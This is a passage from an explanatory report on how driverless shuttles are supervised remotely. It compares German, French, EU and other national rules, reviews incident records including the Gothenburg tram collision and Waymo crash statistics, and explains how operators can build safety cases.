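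The keeper must also arrange for compliance with traffic rules unrelated to driving. The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum gives the example of seat belts, since the vehicle was not expected to be able to check that passengers wear them. On a shuttle without an attendant, the keeper might use belt sensors or announcements, or have the supervisor look at the cabin before departure.

### Some limits are already in the ordinance

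In addition to the operator's own limits, the ordinance generally restricts acceleration to 2.4 m/s² for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, and it applies the same figure to braking in one of its collision tests. A manufacturer may exceed this figure for verifiable reasons, for example when everyone on board is wearing a seat belt.

At 20 km/h, with the ADS reacting in 0.3 seconds, a shuttle that brakes at 2.4 m/s² needs 8.1 m to stop, compared with 6.8 m at the 3 m/s² in the earlier example. It would still stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 m ahead. A sudden stop in Columbus threw a passenger from her seat, so a limit like this seems worth the extra 1.3 m.

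The ordinance also requires manufacturers to assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². The researchers who proposed the RSS distance rules wanted regulators to set this value. The cautious assumption adds little to the distance a slow shuttle must keep. When the shuttle and the car ahead are both travelling at 20 km/h, assuming 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² increases the minimum gap from 5.5 m to 5.9 m.

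When the shuttle turns or crosses in front of traffic that has priority, that traffic must be more than three seconds away from the point of a possible collision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 m in three seconds, so the shuttle needs to detect it from farther away than that. If it can't, the junction should not be in its operating area. The memorandum suggests that places such as level crossings without barriers might have to be left out for similar reasons.

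### Testing needs a person on the spot

The rules are much stricter during testing. Under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act, a technical supervisor must be present and monitor a driverless test vehicle continuously. The ordinance also requires that it be possible to override the vehicle on the spot at any time. The KBA can exempt test vehicles from many technical requirements, but not from this one.

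Continuous monitoring is most useful on new routes anyway, so the difficulty comes after testing. A company must already be ready when regular service begins, but it can't collect evidence about driving with nobody on board until then.

The authority that approves an operating area can partly solve this problem by banning passengers and goods for an initial period. The shuttle can then drive its route empty, with the supervisor in the control centre. Operators of the first shuttles should probably ask for this ban even if the authority doesn't impose it.

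Few companies had reached that point by June 2024. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport reported 91 approved systems under trial permits, of which about ten were roughly at Level 4.

### Who is liable in Germany

Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a person injured by a shuttle can claim from its keeper without proving that anyone was at fault. This is the general rule for motor vehicles, and the keeper must have insurance to cover such claims. The keeper must also ensure that the supervisor's tasks are carried out, so it can't avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor to run the control centre.

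A supervisor who carelessly releases a dangerous manoeuvre may be personally liable too. A supervisor who missed a danger that the vehicle never signalled would probably be harder to blame, because the law doesn't require the supervisor to watch. A claim would more likely focus on the vehicle, and therefore on its manufacturer. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, secure the vehicle against attack and formally declare that it meets the technical requirements.

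Evidence will often decide such cases. The Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, network delay, the number and times of released manoeuvres, and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. The vehicle must record these data whenever the supervisor intervenes and in accidents, near misses, unplanned lane changes and disruptions to the service. Injured people can demand the data they need for a claim. The KBA can also obtain the supervisor's name and qualifications.

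The list does not include camera images. After a mistake like the one in Austin, the records would show when the supervisor answered and how long the signal took, but perhaps not what the supervisor saw. Where data protection law allows, an operator should keep the images, because they are the best evidence of whether the supervisor, the video or the question was at fault.

### Remote driving is a separate German regime

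Since 1 December 2025, people in Germany may also drive vehicles from a control centre, under a different ordinance and for a trial period of five years. Under the rules, which the law firm Bird & Bird describes in *Germany*, the remote driver legally counts as the driver while controlling the vehicle, and so has to watch the road throughout. The speed limit is 80 km/h.

Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years and complete special training, but they don't need an engineering degree. The vehicle's keeper must employ them and can't buy the service from an outside company. The vehicle needs its own KBA licence and an approved operating area. If the connection fails, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

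A shuttle operator might want to combine the two regimes, with the ADS driving in normal operation and a remote driver taking over when it gets stuck. The operator would presumably need approval under both ordinances and staff who meet the requirements of both.

Treating a remote person as the driver also creates some odd problems. Bird & Bird ask how a remote driver is supposed to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure a load or wait at the scene of an accident. Driverless shuttles have the same problem with warning triangles, but for them the law at least assigns some of the driver's duties to the keeper and the supervisor.

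### France and the European Union

France also lets staff help a driverless vehicle from outside without driving it. Decree 2021-873 covers automated transport on fixed routes or in fixed areas, which suits shuttles. Only authorized people may give the vehicle instructions, and a 2022 order governs how they get authorization.

The decree focuses mainly on the service as a whole. The organization behind a service must demonstrate that the vehicles, the route and the remote staff are safe together, and an independent approved body assesses the demonstration before passengers travel. It therefore makes sense to decide case by case how many vehicles each person may supervise, since a number that is safe on a quiet business park may not be safe in a town centre.

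Under Ordinance 2021-443, a driver is not criminally liable for the ADS's manoeuvres while it is in control and is being used as intended. If someone dies or is injured, the manufacturer can be criminally liable instead, but only if it was at fault. Victims can generally claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer without having to prove fault.

European Union rules apply to the vehicle itself. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer can obtain type approval for a fully automated vehicle, and Germany now accepts this approval in place of its own permit. The regulation allows a remote intervention operator to help if the manufacturer's safety concept provides for it, but the operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the automated driving system must keep driving. The approval doesn't replace permission to use particular streets, which remains a national matter.

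A United Nations regulation on automated driving is meant to bring national requirements closer together. In February 2026, the industry association Bitkom still described the regulation as forthcoming and wanted Germany to prepare by adopting the regulation's safety standard, the absence of unreasonable risk.

The human-oversight article of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles approved under the EU's type-approval rules, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for those vehicles.

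### Other countries

**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. For vehicles with no responsible person on board, the Act provides for an operator, a licensed organization that has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. A separate permit scheme covers passenger services. After an accident, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

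Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on officially approved routes since March 2025. An operator monitors them from a control centre, though not necessarily by watching the road continuously.

In Japan, companies have been able to run Level 4 services since April 2023 with permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. They must appoint a supervisor, who is not legally a driver and who works either on board or at a remote post with video and sound from the vehicle.

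In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states mostly regulate how companies use vehicles on the road. No general federal rule sets how many vehicles a remote supervisor may oversee or how quickly that person must respond. California's AB 1777 focuses on emergencies. From July 2026, it requires manufacturers to provide a telephone line for emergency services and a way for officers beside a vehicle to speak to a remote person. The long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut show that answering quickly matters as much as having a line.

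**Singapore** requires a safety operator in each Punggol shuttle. Of the countries here, it comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring in passenger service, although the companies are already training staff for when the operators are no longer required.

| Rules | Must a person watch continuously? | What the person may do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, regular service | No, but someone must always be ready | Release or specify a manoeuvre; deactivate | The keeper, without proof of fault; others if they were at fault |
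| Germany, testing | Yes, on the spot | Override or deactivate | As in regular service |
| Germany, remote driving | Yes | Steer and brake | The remote driver as driver, along with the keeper |
| France | No driver is needed in a fully automated vehicle | Give instructions that the ADS carries out | The manufacturer under criminal law, if at fault; an insurer for compensation |
| EU type approval | No | Help, but not drive | National law decides |
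| United Kingdom | No, for a vehicle authorized as self-driving | Detect and respond to problems for a licensed operator | The insurer first, then whoever was at fault |
| Singapore, Punggol shuttles | Yes, on board | Take over or brake | The general law on accidents |

### What industry and critics want to change

Most of the detailed proposals for Germany come from Bitkom, whose members would benefit from cheaper and faster approvals. The association says the move from testing to regular service has stalled in Germany while other countries advance.

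Its best-known demand is that an organization should be able to act as technical supervisor, on the model of the British licensed operator. The government had rejected this in 2021 because it feared that a company's internal arrangements could interfere with the supervisor's duties. An organization can guarantee round-the-clock cover better than one person can, but it can also understaff the control room and leave nobody clearly to blame. The law could allow an organization to hold the role and still require a named person to be in charge of each shift. The amendments of May 2026 kept the requirement for a natural person.

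Bitkom also wants to drop the engineering degree requirement, arguing persuasively that a degree doesn't prove someone can work safely with a particular ADS. The agent in Austin had to recognize a loading school bus, and knowledge of mechanics would not have helped. Training on the vehicle and a realistic practical test are better evidence of ability, and helpers already qualify largely this way.

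Bitkom also worries about the phrase "at all times". A mobile connection drops briefly when a vehicle moves between networks, and an authority that took the phrase literally could suspend a service because of such a gap. Bitkom suggests counting the requirement as met if there are suitable backups. That seems reasonable as long as the rules also limit how long a gap may last. Otherwise a shuttle could drive for minutes with nobody able to stop it.

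Bitkom's proposals on maintenance are weaker. It would let manufacturers decide how often to carry out the inspection now due every 90 days, and let automatic self-tests replace the daily test drive. Self-tests are good at finding faults that engineers have anticipated. But a shuttle whose lidar has gradually lost range may pass one, and a person who drives the loop each morning might notice that it brakes late. These checks become more valuable when an operator stops watching its shuttles during the day.

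Bitkom proposes two steps for testing. Companies could first run vehicles with no one on board after the KBA has approved the vehicle but before the local authority has approved the area. Later, under a trial permit, they could carry a closed group of passengers without staff on board. The second step would provide useful evidence about how passengers behave without staff. It would also put people in vehicles that do not yet have a full permit, so it needs strict limits on speed and place.

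The association points out that the ordinance does not specify how fire crews and police should communicate with the supervisor, and suggests California as a model. The manufacturer must already give emergency crews a safe and visible way to shut down the automated driving. A common telephone number or loudspeaker link would also let them talk to the supervisor, at little cost.

Liability is the hardest of the proposals to settle. Bitkom wants the fleet operator to bear the main responsibility for daily operation, because the operator controls monitoring, interventions and maintenance. The manufacturer's liability would be clearly separate. This would change little for many shuttle services, where the operator is already the keeper. It would matter more where a town owns the shuttles, one company runs them and another staffs the control room. The town could then be liable for a wrong answer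 from a control-room worker it does not employ.

Bird & Bird report that many who commented on the draft remote-driving rules wanted responsibility to lie with whoever operates the remote-control technology, not with the vehicle's keeper. In October 2024, the conference of German transport ministers also considered the legal basis for the trial unsuitable, but the federal ministry went ahead. The trial runs until late 2030 and is a chance to work out who should be responsible for an accident when a remote driver's video is delayed.

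## What has happened where shuttles run with nobody on board to watch them?

Driverless shuttles have carried passengers without a safety operator on board in several countries, and the published accounts describe few incidents and no serious injuries. But most of these services were small, slow or short, and in most of them somebody watched the vehicle from a control centre. This is decent evidence that a shuttle can run safely with nobody on board, but much weaker evidence on whether someone has to watch it remotely.

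### Services without a safety operator

The Rotterdam ParkShuttle is by far the oldest of these services. It has linked a metro station with a business park since 1999, with some long interruptions. It runs in its own lane and meets cars and pedestrians only at crossings, so its record is closer to that of an airport people mover than to that of a shuttle on a campus street.

Later services have shared roads with other users. ITS International reports that an EasyMile shuttle at a medical campus in Toulouse, France, drove a 600 m route among cyclists, pedestrians, cars and buses, first with a supervisor on board and then without one. Another EasyMile shuttle ran on demand inside a technology park in Kongsberg, Norway. According to Future Transport-News' *Fully Driverless Shuttle Service Launched at Kongsberg Technology Park*, the site was closed to ordinary traffic, but lorries, forklifts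 and pedestrians used the same roads.

Tampere, in Finland, has removed the safety drivers from a regular bus line. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reports that the local transport authority, Nysse, considered this safe based on its experience and test results with drivers on board. The buses hold up to 12 passengers, who must wear seat belts. They have room for prams but no ramp or wheelchair space.

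A dash in the table means the published accounts give no figure or mention no incident. A small pilot could have had minor incidents that nobody reported.

| Service | Without a safety operator | Road and top speed | Distance | Remote staff | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Since 1999, with interruptions | Own lane with crossings | – | Control room for the fleet | Two empty vehicles collided in 2005 |
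| Toulouse | From late 2021 | 600 m of shared road | – | Control centre with live video | – |
| Kongsberg | About 2021, for the last part of a pilot that ended in October | 3.4 km on a closed site with mixed traffic | – | Continuous monitoring by camera | – |
| Eiheiji, Japan | Since May 2023 | Former railway line shared with walkers and cyclists, 12 km/h | – | One person for up to three vehicles | Touched a parked bicycle in October 2023 |
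| Valence, France (WeRide) | From 2025, according to the company | Roads around a business park | – | Remote supervision | – |
| Tampere | Since 24 June 2026 | Regular bus line, 25 km/h | – | Remote monitoring, number per vehicle not given | – |
| Stavanger, Norway | First trip in spring 2026 | City streets, typically 40 km/h | – | Live video, and approval of some manoeuvres | – |
| Tallinn Airport | Authorized in August 2026 | Set routes between hangars | About 1,000 km a week | One person per vehicle | – |
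| Zurich Airport | Since early September 2026 | Airport roads that cross no taxiways, 30 km/h | A small part of 15,000 km | Monitoring from a remote cockpit | – |

Atlanta's ATL Spoke shuttles are missing from the table because they always have an attendant on board who can take manual control. The attendant is easy to overlook in WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026), which opens with the statement that drivers won't be with the vehicles. A command centre also monitors the shuttles continuously, according to Megginson's *Atlanta launches autonomous transit shuttle service* (2026).

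Clayton Tino, president of Beep, the company that runs the shuttles, says in Mass Transit's *Atlanta Beltline launches ATL Spoke autonomous shuttle pilot service* that individual automated vehicles can drive themselves safely but still need coordinated operation and supervision. The attendants may stay for other reasons, such as answering questions, but while they are there, the service can't test whether the vehicles drive safely without them.

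Stavanger is a borderline case. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026), a representative stays on the bus to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems, but is not a driver. The role is much like that of the passenger attendant described earlier, so nobody on board has the job of watching the road.

#### Claims to be first

Nearly every company in the table has described its service as the first of its kind. Auve Tech, which makes the Tallinn shuttles, claims the first authorized airport passenger service in Europe without an onboard safety operator. EasyMile says that in 2018 it became the first to run a Level 4 shuttle at a business park, and that it has set up ten fully driverless services.

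Most claims to be first in Europe depend on what the company chooses to count. In July 2026 Teknisk Ukeblad called the Stavanger bus the first in Europe to run on roads without a safety driver. Tampere had removed its safety drivers four weeks earlier, and the Toulouse shuttle had shared a road with cars and buses years before that. The claim may still hold for a bus of that size on that kind of street. Immo-Invest's *Autonomous shuttle buses reach new test phase at the airport* predicted that Zurich would become the first airport in Europe with such a service if its tests succeeded. By the time the tests began, the airport was calling itself one of the first.

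### Someone is still watching from a distance

In Kongsberg, specially trained bus drivers continuously monitored the shuttle from a control centre. Cameras filmed the inside and outside of the shuttle, and the drivers could stop it remotely. They did the same job as a safety operator on board, but they saw less of the street and could not stop the shuttle as quickly.

Tallinn has one remote supervisor per shuttle, so the supervisors could watch continuously, but AviationPros does not describe what they do between alarms. Zurich's remote staff monitor the journeys and can intervene to support the vehicles. A safe week at any of these three places could be due to the ADS, the remote supervisor or both, so it can't be counted as a safe week of envelope supervision.

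Stavanger combines continuous monitoring with responses to requests from the bus. Staff can watch the bus at any time on live video sent over a 5G network. They also help when it sends a request, and it needs their permission to change lanes or pass another vehicle. This requirement fits supervision by limits well, because the manoeuvres that need approval are known in advance and the bus can wait for an answer.

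The live video is of limited use for stopping a bus at the speeds in Stavanger. A person in a control centre would need about 40 m to stop a bus travelling at 40 km/h, compared with 24 m for the ADS, assuming the same reaction times, delays and braking of 3 m/s² as earlier.

The suppliers want one person to look after several vehicles. Olav Madland's company, Applied Autonomy, provides the control-centre software in both Kongsberg and Stavanger. He says one operator can already support and supervise many vehicles at once, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Norwegia wprowadza autonomiczny autobus bez kierowcy do ruchu miejskiego*. EasyMile makes a similar claim. Its supervisors can talk to passengers, reset a vehicle, start or resume its trip and save its records, none of which requires them to follow the driving. But they also get live pictures from four 360-degree cameras on each vehicle, and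 EasyMile does not publish how much of a shift they spend looking at those pictures.

Operators could measure how much the watching contributes by recording each time a remote supervisor acts before the vehicle raises an alarm or sends a request. If the supervisors in Tallinn never needed to do this in a year, the case for watching each shuttle would be weaker. If they did it every week and prevented collisions, the shuttles would not be ready for envelope supervision.

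#### The bicycle in Eiheiji

The shuttle service in Eiheiji provides the closest thing to the missing evidence, because one person there supervises up to three vehicles and can't give each of them full attention. On 29 October 2023, one of the vehicles touched a bicycle parked beside its path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service until March 2024.

The vehicle's image recognition had failed to identify the bicycle, which had no rider, so nothing triggered a stop and a request for help. A protective field might have stopped the vehicle anyway. Because the vehicle was moving at no more than 12 km/h and hit only a parked bicycle, the failure was discovered with little harm.

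### How Zurich took the driver out

Zurich Airport has removed the safety drivers from its two shuttle buses in stages. The buses, supplied by the Chinese company WeRide, carry airport employees between a staff entrance and a maintenance depot.

1. In March 2025 the pilot began. The buses first drove without passengers while the airport set up its computer systems and carried out hundreds of test drives.
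2. From June 2025 employees could ride, with a safety driver in each vehicle, according to Bus-News' *Autonomous shuttle buses reach level 3 automation at Zurich Airport*.
3. In May 2026 the safety driver moved from behind the wheel to the back seat. Staff in a remote cockpit began to monitor the journeys as well, as Zurich Airport's *Autonomous shuttle for personnel* explains.
4. At the beginning of September 2026 the buses started to drive with nobody on board. The remote cockpit took over the monitoring.
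5. After about four weeks of empty trips, the airport expected to let employees back on.
6. In the future, the airport wants one person to monitor several buses.

The back-seat stage is the cleverest part of this plan. A person in the back can't quickly take the wheel, so the bus has to steer without help, but that person can still see the road directly while the remote staff learn the job. If the person on board and the remote staff disagree about what happened at a junction, the airport can check whether the cameras missed something.

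The airport also begins each new stage by testing the buses empty, so no passengers can fall if a bus brakes too hard on its first day without a driver. The people in the cockpit are former safety drivers, retrained for the new role, who know how these buses behave on this route and where they tend to hesitate. The airport will eventually need people who have never worked as safety drivers, and they may need more training to notice the same things.

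Removing the safety driver took longer than planned. In 2025 Raphaël Glaesener, who manages the project, expected the first tests without one by the end of that year at the earliest. They began about eight months after that. The delay is probably a good sign, since a staged plan is of little use if each stage ends on a fixed date regardless of results. However, the airport has not published the results a bus had to achieve before moving to the next stage, so other operators can copy only the order of the stages.

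Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026) describes the latest step as reaching Level 4, although SAE's levels don't depend on where the staff sit. The airport has changed who watches the buses and from where, but it has not yet tried running them with nobody watching. Its plan to have one person oversee several buses wouldn't necessarily change that, because that person might still be expected to follow every bus on a screen.

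An airport is also an easier place than a town to run shuttles with nobody on board. Everyone near the buses works there, most hold a permit, and the airport can tell drivers to keep their distance because the buses may brake suddenly.

### The tram collision in Gothenburg

On 25 May 2026 a tram ran into the back of an automated bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, about an hour after the bus's first trip with passengers. The bus had a safety driver on board, so the crash was not a failure of driverless service. News reports about Stavanger's approval often mention the crash because both cities used the same model, a Karsan e-ATAK with Adastec driving software, and the same operator, Vy.

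The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarizes Vy's internal investigation. The bus was driving itself when an amphibious tour bus came the other way, and the safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated driving system braked hard, bringing the bus from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling at 28 km/h about 12 m behind hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though some passengers went to hospital to be checked.

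Vy concluded that the tram had probably been too close, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Both conclusions seem fair. The bus slowed at an average of 2.6 m/s², gentler than the emergency braking in the examples above and close to the 2.4 m/s² that German rules use for vehicles with standing passengers. If the bus braked evenly, it covered about 11 m before it stopped, so the tram had roughly 23 m in which to stop. A tram driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel half that distance before braking, and would then have to brake at about 2.8 m/s², slightly harder than the bus did.

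The safety driver was little help here, despite noticing the tour bus and responding sensibly, because the ADS then reacted much more strongly. A person in a control centre would have had even less chance to prevent it. Better limits might have helped. The ADS could brake more gently when a vehicle is close behind and there is enough room ahead, or the operator could keep the bus off streets with trams.

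Other operators have the same difficulty. Nysse, like Zurich Airport, asks other drivers to leave a good gap behind its vehicles. The automated vehicle is usually not blamed when another driver hits it from behind, as in two of the Singapore incidents, but its passengers are still in a crash. Operators should count these crashes when they judge whether their braking limits suit the traffic.

Gothenburg's bus had an earlier incident in October 2025, during a low-speed test drive. It led to a damage claim and questions about replacing the mount of a lidar sensor. According to The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*, the report that the Swedish authorities released doesn't describe what happened. Without that description, such records are of little use to other cities that want to buy the same vehicle.

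The authorities withdrew the bus's permit in the summer (Ålandstidningen, *Självkörande buss krockade*, 2026). The regional transport company later gave up that part of the project. Its project leader, Per Nyrenius, said the traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for today's technology (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*).

Norway kept its approval for Stavanger, and the differences between Stavanger and Gothenburg partly justify treating them differently. The Gothenburg route ran for about 5 km among cars and trams, according to Dagens PS's *Självkörande buss krockade med spårvagn i Göteborg*, and the bus had driven in the city centre only since March. Automated buses had been on Stavanger's streets since 2022. The Norwegian transport minister, Jon Ivar Nygård, also pointed out that the city has roads reserved for buses.

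Gry Johansen of the Norwegian road authority said tests had shown that the bus reacts to pedestrians at crossings and behaves at least as well as any good driver, according to Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*. She gave no figures to support the comparison. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* notes that Norway requires a detailed safety case for each deployment. That safety case is a better basis for a decision than the same bus's record in another city.

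### How little a short record proves

A safe record of a few thousand kilometres is compatible with a rather dangerous vehicle. Suppose serious events happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The chance that none happens in n kilometres is:

P = e^(−rn)

Statisticians find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting the chance of such a record at 5 per cent and solving for r. The answer is almost exactly 3/n, so this is called the rule of three. It is a 95 per cent upper bound, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would happen less than once in 20 tries.

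The buses at Zurich Airport had covered more than 15,000 km by September 2026. The airport has not published a count of serious events. Even if there were none, the upper bound on the rate would be one per 5,000 km, or about one every seven weeks for a bus that drove 100 km a day.

| Distance without a serious event | 95% upper bound | Time needed at 1,000 km a week |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 km | One per 5,000 km | 15 weeks |
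| 300,000 km | One per 100,000 km | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000,000 km | One per 1,000,000 km | About 58 years |

The Tallinn shuttles drive about 1,000 km a week, so they would need 58 years without a serious event to show a rate below one per million kilometres. With one event, they would need about 91 years. That is too long to wait, and the vehicles would be replaced many times in the meantime.

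One event per 5,000 km is only an upper bound on the rate, and Zurich's buses may well be hundreds of times safer than that. The record is not enough to tell a very safe bus from a mediocre one. The evidence is weaker still because safety drivers were on board for nearly all of the kilometres recorded. At the pilot's average pace, four weeks of empty trips would add fewer than 800 km, which is enough to find out whether the remote cockpit works but far too little to measure how often the buses crash.

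Singapore's 189,300 km without an injury crash give a stronger upper bound, one per 63,000 km, but again with safety operators on board.

Larger fleets collect evidence faster. A hundred shuttles, each covering as many kilometres a month as Tallinn's whole service, would need about seven months to reach three million kilometres. Operators could reach that total sooner by pooling their records, but only for vehicles with the same software on similar roads. Driving at 12 km/h on a Japanese footpath provides little evidence about how safely a bus would drive at 40 km/h in a Norwegian tunnel. Software updates cause the same problem within a single service, since records from before an update may not show how the vehicle drives afterwards.

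Auve Tech reports an average autonomy rate of 99.9 per cent for its Tallinn shuttles. If that is a share of distance, a person or some other system still drives about 1 km of the 1,000 km each week. The rate measures how often the shuttles need help, which is useful for planning staff. It doesn't show whether the other 999 km were safe, because a shuttle that never recognized a hazard would also score very well.

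Less serious events are more informative because they happen more often. If a shuttle brakes hard once every 500 km, Tallinn's service would record about 100 cases a year, enough to tell whether a software change had made much difference. The operator would still need reason to believe that fewer hard stops mean fewer injuries.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the largest record of driving without continuous monitoring. Their crash record tests the request-driven arrangement on a scale that no shuttle service can match. Waymo reported four million miles a week in early 2026, a rate at which its fleet covers 15,000 km in under half an hour.

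In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared these crashes with those of human drivers. They counted the crashes of Waymo cars with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. For the human figures, they used crashes reported to the police in the same areas. They left out motorways, where Waymo carried almost no passengers at the time, and adjusted for the crashes that people don't report and for the streets where Waymo drives most.

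Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. The cars also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The biggest reduction, 96 per cent, was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since extended the comparison to well over 100 million miles, with similar results for serious injuries.

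A difference this large is strong evidence and hard to explain away, but there are two reasons for caution. Waymo employees did the analysis, although they published it in a peer-reviewed journal and Waymo releases much of the data. The result also depends on the human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. A sober professional in a new minibus would be harder to beat, and is probably the right comparison when a driverless shuttle would replace a trained driver.

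Deaths are harder to compare. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticized Waymo over school buses, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate, and several times as far if some deaths occurred. Waymo will reach such distances, but the 56.7 million miles in the study were not enough.

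Some dangerous mistakes don't appear in crash figures. The robotaxi that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the crash rate didn't change. A shuttle passenger who falls during a sudden stop, as in Columbus, might also go uncounted if the vehicle touches nothing. Falls are a much greater concern for shuttles than for robotaxis, whose passengers sit in car seats with belts.

A shuttle operator would therefore be mistaken to use Waymo's numbers as evidence that its own shuttles are safe. Those numbers reflect one company's sensors and software after years of testing with people on board. A slower shuttle on a fixed route has an easier job in many respects, and its crashes should be less severe. But its ADS might still miss one parked bicycle in a thousand, and Waymo's record can't rule that out.

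Waymo's record shows that an ADS can drive in city traffic with fewer injury crashes than human drivers while staff wait for requests, so continuous human monitoring is not always necessary for safe driving. A shuttle operator that wants to do without such monitoring has to show that its own vehicle detects hazards reliably enough, and at 1,000 km a week it can't show this by counting crashes.

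## How is a safety case made for supervising limits instead of commands?

An operator that can't prove its shuttles are safe by counting crashes has to argue from smaller claims that it can test. Engineers call this argument a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), from the publisher of an American standard for driverless vehicles, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For envelope supervision, the operator has to explain why people are safe when nobody is watching the road.

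### Seven claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Inside its envelope, the shuttle drives safely with no human help | Track tests, simulation and recorded trips, including what the shuttle would have done each time a safety operator stepped in |
| The shuttle detects when it is leaving the envelope | Staged faults and bad weather, checked against separate instruments |
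| The stop it then makes is tolerable at every point of the route | A survey of the whole route, covering traffic behind, standing passengers and no-stop zones |
| Answers from staff can't easily make it unsafe | Trials with deliberately wrong, late and missing answers |
| Staffing meets demand | Records of requests and waits, and an exercise in which every shuttle asks at once |
| Someone independent reviews each change to a limit | A log of changes with reasons and approvals, and a practice run at undoing one |
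| Data from service would reveal a decline | Thresholds fixed in advance, and trials showing that planted faults set them off |

An operator can make the first claim easier to support by narrowing the envelope, for instance by stopping in light rain instead of heavy rain. But the shuttle then reaches its limits more often, so it has to detect more exits, make more unplanned stops and send more requests.

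France has detailed guidance on the second claim. It comes from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, which also covers automated road transport. The guidance isn't binding, but operators that follow it can presume they meet the legal safety principle. The *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) requires the system to recognize when it leaves its approved conditions, carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and inform the operator. The system must also anticipate predictable exits from those conditions, such as nightfall for a shuttle approved only for daylight. Slowing down doesn't count as an exit if engineers have assessed the slower mode in advance, so a shuttle might continue through drizzle at 10 km/h.

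The third claim has to hold for the worst places on the route as well as the average street. STRMTG calls for extra analysis where one collision could kill many people. One of its examples is a shuttle hitting a tram at over 15 km/h on a double-track line, because the tram could derail into another tram. STRMTG also warns that a braking limit chosen to prevent falls inside the vehicle may conflict with the braking needed to avoid a collision.

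### Does the case depend on someone watching?

An assessor can tell which kind of supervision a safety case supports by checking whether any of its claims relies on a person noticing a hazard unprompted within seconds. If one does, the safety case depends on continuous monitoring, and the operator can't remove that monitoring without changing the shuttle, the route or the limits.

By this test, Continental's prototype needed continuous monitoring, because Strauß and colleagues calculated its minimum distances from the safety operator's reaction time. The safety case was sound for a prototype with someone on board.

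The dependence can be harder to find. An operator might support the first claim with 100,000 km driven without injuries, but always with safety operators who may have prevented some collisions.

A request for permission can also hide a need for continuous monitoring. A shuttle that can't detect traffic from the side may request permission from the remote supervisor to cross a junction. The supervisor looks and answers, but a motorcycle might appear two seconds later. Only the supervisor could notice it, so the safety case relies on the supervisor watching until the shuttle has crossed. The operator could give the supervisor no other tasks during the crossing, but a stop command might still arrive too late, so a roadside sensor would be safer. The safety case therefore has to establish whether each manoeuvre, on each stretch of road, depends on a person watching.

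A supervisor who has ten minutes to notice a stranded shuttle on a map doesn't need to watch continuously. Passengers can provide extra protection by pressing the emergency button, but the safety case can't rely on them because the shuttle may be empty.

The French Ministry for Transportation says that a safety demonstration must cover remote intervention if the system relies on it to operate safely, as well as other remote tasks that affect safety. An operator whose control-room staff are essential to safety therefore has to provide evidence about their training, their screens and what happens when they are absent.

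### An estimate in numbers

The figures here are illustrative, not measurements from any shuttle.

Suppose a shuttle leaves its envelope once per 1,000 km. It fails to detect one exit in 1,000, and one in ten of those missed exits harms somebody:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per km

The shuttle also sends one request per 100 km. Staff answer one in 200 wrongly, the shuttle fails to reject one in ten of the wrong answers, and one in 100 of those it accepts causes harm:

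1/100 × 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 20 million per km

Together, these give one harmful event per 6.7 million km. A service driving 1,000 km a week would have one about every 128 years, and a fleet of 100 shuttles each driving that distance would have one about every 15 months. The estimate leaves out harm inside the envelope and harm from the stops, which the operator would have to add.

Splitting up the risk lets engineers test each part much sooner than the whole. By the rule of three, 3,000 exits without a miss would support a miss rate of no more than one in 1,000. Collecting that many exits on the road would take 3 million km, but on a test track engineers can cover a lidar, cut the connection or spray water at the sensors many times a day. Staged exits include only the problems that somebody thought of, so the real miss rate could be higher.

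#### What a watcher would change

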